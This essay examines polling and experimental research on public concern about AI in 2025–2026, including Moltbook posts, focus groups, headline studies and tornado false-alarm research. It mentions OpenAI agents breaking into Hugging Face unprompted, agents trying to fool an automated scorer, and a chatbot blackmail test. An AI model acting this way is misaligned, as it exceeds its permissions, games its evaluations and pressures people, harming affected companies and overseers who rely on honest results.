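Worry about jobs is the most obvious alternative explanation for the public's pessimism about AI in 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose almost as much, from 44% to 55%. Gallup and Pew also recorded growing pessimism about jobs.

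Pew's figures by age make the connection more convincing.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% to 55% | 61% to 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% to 51% | 66% to 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% to 47% | 69% to 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% to 59% | 58% to 63% |

The four groups fall in the same order whether ranked by how much their concern changed or by how much their expectations about jobs worsened. Four groups are too few to prove a connection, and young adults may also see more viral posts about AI than older adults do. But young adults are starting their careers, and worry about a shrinking job market lasts longer than worry about a viral post.

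Fear of job losses explains the trend in YouGov's polling on extinction less well, because the two concerns seem to move separately. In June 2025, when concern about extinction had just risen, only 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, down from 48% in August 2024. By April 2026 that share had risen again to 41%, but concern about extinction had hardly changed.

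Surveys don't clearly show how everyday use affects opinion of AI. Use is growing, and Quinnipiac found that the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in under a year. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. This suggests that growing use should make opinion more favorable, but YouGov's second poll in April 2023 found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Age may explain some of this gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. Frequent users may also believe that AI is powerful, which is a reason both to like it and to fear it.

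In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 45% for the replacement of human jobs. Of these concerns, the one about oversight is closest to what went wrong at OpenAI, and it was already widespread three months before the break-in.

### Questions nobody seems to have asked

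Poll questions directly about Moltbook or the Hugging Face break-in are hard to find. The published questions from Pew's February survey, both Annenberg waves and YouGov's April survey don't mention Moltbook, although all were conducted after its launch. Pollsters could have learned the most by asking people whether they had heard of Moltbook and who they thought had written the posts, then comparing the worries of those who believed the agents were plotting with the worries of those who knew that people had faked some of the screenshots.

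Even good polls that track concern over time can't establish whether the public is well calibrated. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may be very concerned because the loss would be total, while someone who puts it at one in five may not be worried. To measure calibration, pollsters would need to ask for probabilities, preferably about events that will be settled within a few years, such as whether an agent will break into another company's systems.

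Reliable trends are scarce even in the United States. Our World in Data, which tracks YouGov's long-running questions on automation and machine intelligence, points out that most surveys of AI opinion cover only one point in time. Other countries have less data. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings in September 2026, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of the break-in from that of everything said about AI afterwards. There are no comparable before-and-after polls for China, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Singapore, where officials responded to OpenClaw, so it isn't known whether the public there shared their concerns.

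## Whether vivid demonstrations improve or distort judgment

Opinion polls can't isolate the effect of one alarming story about AI agents, and hardly anyone seems to have run a controlled test of how people respond to a viral agent experiment. The best substitutes are focus groups that heard about the Hugging Face break-in, experiments with headlines and articles about AI, and studies of how people respond to tornado warnings in places with many false alarms.

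### The argument that they help

People can easily agree with an abstract warning about AI escaping human control and then forget it. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* described "the next public AI scares" as a welcome chance to shift the debate, though it advised against fear-mongering. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI safety now needed people to explain its findings to the rest of the world. He had recently appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI.

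Some psychological research supports this view. *Narrative visualizations*, a paper on communicating risk, summarizes research in which anecdotes persuaded people more than statistics did when a threat was serious, perhaps because stories are concrete and easier to remember. But it also cites a study in which people were less likely to notice a flawed conclusion when a science news report included an anecdote, and it notes that people often become less affected by anecdotes after hearing several.

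Supporters of early warnings also argue that false alarms do much less harm than disasters. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, wrote on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a warning, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one wolf. Simon Willison made a more specific appeal for precautions. Fortune (2026) reported that he called Moltbook his "current pick" for the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after people ignored safety warnings. He was worried about prompt injection, so a reader drawn in by the robot religion could have got a useful warning.

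Some people who worry about AI doubt that demonstrations can do much more than this. A commenter on *Some have delusional optimism about [...]*, a LessWrong post by Steven Byrnes, wrote that demonstrating a capability convinces only people who doubted it existed. Someone who thinks an AI could seize power but wouldn't can watch a safe demonstration and reply that nothing bad happened. The commenter also disliked such demonstrations because tests can cause accidents, as one did at Chernobyl. OpenAI's hacking test later caused a real break-in.

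### "AI theater"

The best-known criticism came from MIT Technology Review, which called Moltbook "AI theater", according to Business Today. The magazine criticized the fake posts, but in a passage quoted by Schneier on Security, it also described the posts that bots had written as "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set up and prompted the bots.

The science writer Joelle Renstrom similarly argued in WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t* (2026) that a scheduled task could look spontaneous to people who didn't know about the schedule. She thought Moltbook would be most convincing to those who already expected AI to become sentient. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 went further and said that "everything about Moltbook is hype", including its user count.

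These criticisms help explain why people have an incentive to stage viral demonstrations. On Moltbook, a frightening screenshot could help sell a messaging app or raise the price of a token, while routine work such as sorting invoices gave an agent's owner nothing comparable to post.

Critics of extinction talk say it directs fear at the wrong danger. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess catastrophic risks, discusses that editorial and a Washington Post piece that called the danger "purely hypothetical". Another common criticism is that people who hear too many alarms will ignore the one that matters.

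### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, the first on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second on August 13 and 20.

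The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

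This is the most direct evidence that a concrete case can make an abstract danger believable, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size. Focus groups are small, and Engagious reported neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. No control group heard the second script without the Hugging Face story. Engagious had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, and had acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. That acknowledgment alone may have made some skeptics more receptive. There had also been two weeks of news about the break-in, though this probably mattered less because most participants had missed the story.

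The demonstration changed participants' views on policy less than one might expect. In the first round, they had already supported all six proposed measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so any effect on their support for regulation would have been hard to see.

Engagious also tested whether the story persuaded people, which is different from whether they understood it. Engagious wrote in its summary that the OpenAI model engaged in "deception". But METR found, in a report published six days after the last session, that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Participants who pictured a machine lying to its makers would have been right to take the incident seriously but partly wrong about what had happened. The story reminded several participants of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*,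 perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood.

An argument can also change people's minds without any demonstration. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard book event where the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well tended to change their estimates less. The audience chose to attend, so it was hardly typical, and nobody knows whether 70% is closer to the truth than 50%.

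### Extinction headlines and present harms

The claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms has had a much better test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone.

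The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on participants' ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of that many tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values. A low adjusted p-value means chance is unlikely to explain the effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
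|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines had a modest effect on belief in existential danger, since a rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. Only one of the other ratings fell, in the second experiment, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce that drop, so there is little evidence that the headlines also distracted people. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

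This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, which fear of extinction uses up. But *Nature*'s editors were also concerned about what gets discussed and acted on, and legislatures and newspapers have limited time. A survey can't show whether a hearing about blackmailing chatbots displaces one about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also tested headlines rather than demonstrations, and reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from seeing months of coverage.

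Their results fit the advice of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy and communications groups. They argue that extinction messages haven't produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Engagious similarly recommended starting with current problems before turning to Hugging Face and catastrophe.

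### Whether human-like language matters

Critics of words such as "rogue" worry that describing AI in human terms misleads people about its dangers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested such language in an experiment with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. The main texts were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, each in two versions. One version said nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred only to the mechanisms behind them.

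The wording made little or no difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI, the combined data favored the hypothesis of no effect. The result on the other measure was inconclusive. There could still be an effect too small for this sample to detect, or one that builds up over years of exposure.

Of the 815 participants, 97 read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", which included a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward they saw AI's effect on society less positively. The Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for comparing two hypotheses, favored a real change by about 147,000 to 1. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37 to 1, but the questions on that subject differed before and after, which could explain part of the drop. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

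Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, the facts missing from coverage of Anthropic's blackmail test would be a bigger problem than verbs like "threatened". However, their neutral texts didn't describe an agent doing anything alarming, and language that makes an AI sound human might matter more in a story that did.

Human-like descriptions could also make people too relaxed about AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used warm, human-like metaphors for AI tended to trust it more and be more willing to adopt it. Earlier research reviewed in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) is mixed. In one study, human-like qualities made technology seem riskier to some people and safer to others. A friendly assistant with access to its owner's email might therefore mislead people about its risks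 more than a bot that posts manifestos.

### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they offer a good test of the cry-wolf effect. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a warning in their county. They estimated that a county false-alarm rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of having taken protective action. Yet almost 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, so any effect on their behavior didn't depend on an accurate sense of how common false alarms were.

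Results from other studies differ on how large the effect is and whether it exists. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. The average rate in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false. With so little difference between counties, an effect would have been hard to detect.

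A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because researchers can choose the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. False alarms made up 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) in one condition and 38 of 56 (68%) in another. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that people in the second condition trusted the warnings less and followed them less often. The effect was moderate, and forecasts worked better when they included a probability.

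Even a small loss of trust complicates Grace's wolf calculation. Suppose each false alarm makes people 1% less likely to respond to the next one. After 99 false alarms, the response would have fallen to

0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 37%

of its original level. If each false alarm cost 3%, it would fall to about 5%. These rates are invented, and the tornado studies can't supply the right one for AI. The 99 false alarms may still be worth their direct cost, but the village also has to count the people who stay in bed when the wolf comes.

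The effects found in the weather research probably run in the same direction for AI demonstrations but differ in size. A tornado warning covers a specific place and time, comes with instructions to take shelter, and soon turns out to be right or wrong. A demonstration of a dangerous AI agent has no deadline, so nobody can say when it has become a false alarm, and it seldom comes with anything for the public to do. Tornado warnings also come from one weather service, while AI alarms come from laboratories, activists, newspapers and people selling tokens, so a fake Moltbook screenshot might not damage the credibility of a government testing institute at all.

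Honesty may matter more than the number of alarms. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, many people distinguished a reasonable forecast that didn't come true from a warning without good cause, and some of them suspected lies. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer. A staged agent post is more like a deliberate false alarm than a forecast based on good evidence that turned out to be wrong.

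Missing a real danger can also destroy trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, cites lasting criticism of failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand. It suggests describing an alert as a sign of elevated risk instead of a prediction of an eruption. A laboratory could describe its agent tests the same way and say how often the behavior occurred.

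### Underestimating AI and misreading it

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress, which weakens the concern that alarming demonstrations push people who are already too impressed by AI further from the truth. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 24, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

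Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

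Todd chose which forecasts to review, and their errors weren't independent. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. If many forecasters assumed that it wouldn't, a dozen missed predictions may reflect one mistake. Some forecasts were accurate, and others expected faster progress than occurred. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Epoch AI, a research group, found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close but were 20 percentage points too low for scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, which was the ability that mattered at Hugging Face.

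People who underestimate AI's abilities can still misread a demonstration. Forecasting a test score requires judging what a model can do, but understanding a viral post also requires knowing who wrote it, what the agent's instructions were and how many dull posts nobody shared. In February 2026, someone could have believed both that Moltbook's agents were plotting against their owners and that no agent could break into a real company without a person directing it. The first belief had little evidence behind it, and the second turned out to be false in July. The first error doesn't correct the second, because a manifesto that a person typed isn't evidence of what AI can do.

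Exposing a misleading demonstration can leave people just as wrong about the technology. Renstrom was right that people had directed many of the Moltbook posts, but she also wrote that "actual autonomy remains both a myth and a marketing ploy". Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Harlan Stewart, who had traced viral Moltbook screenshots to people marketing their own products, also doubted the posts. But in an article published by Fortune (2026), he said that agents performing tasks autonomously were "not science fiction", and that companies were making rapid progress toward much more powerful ones.
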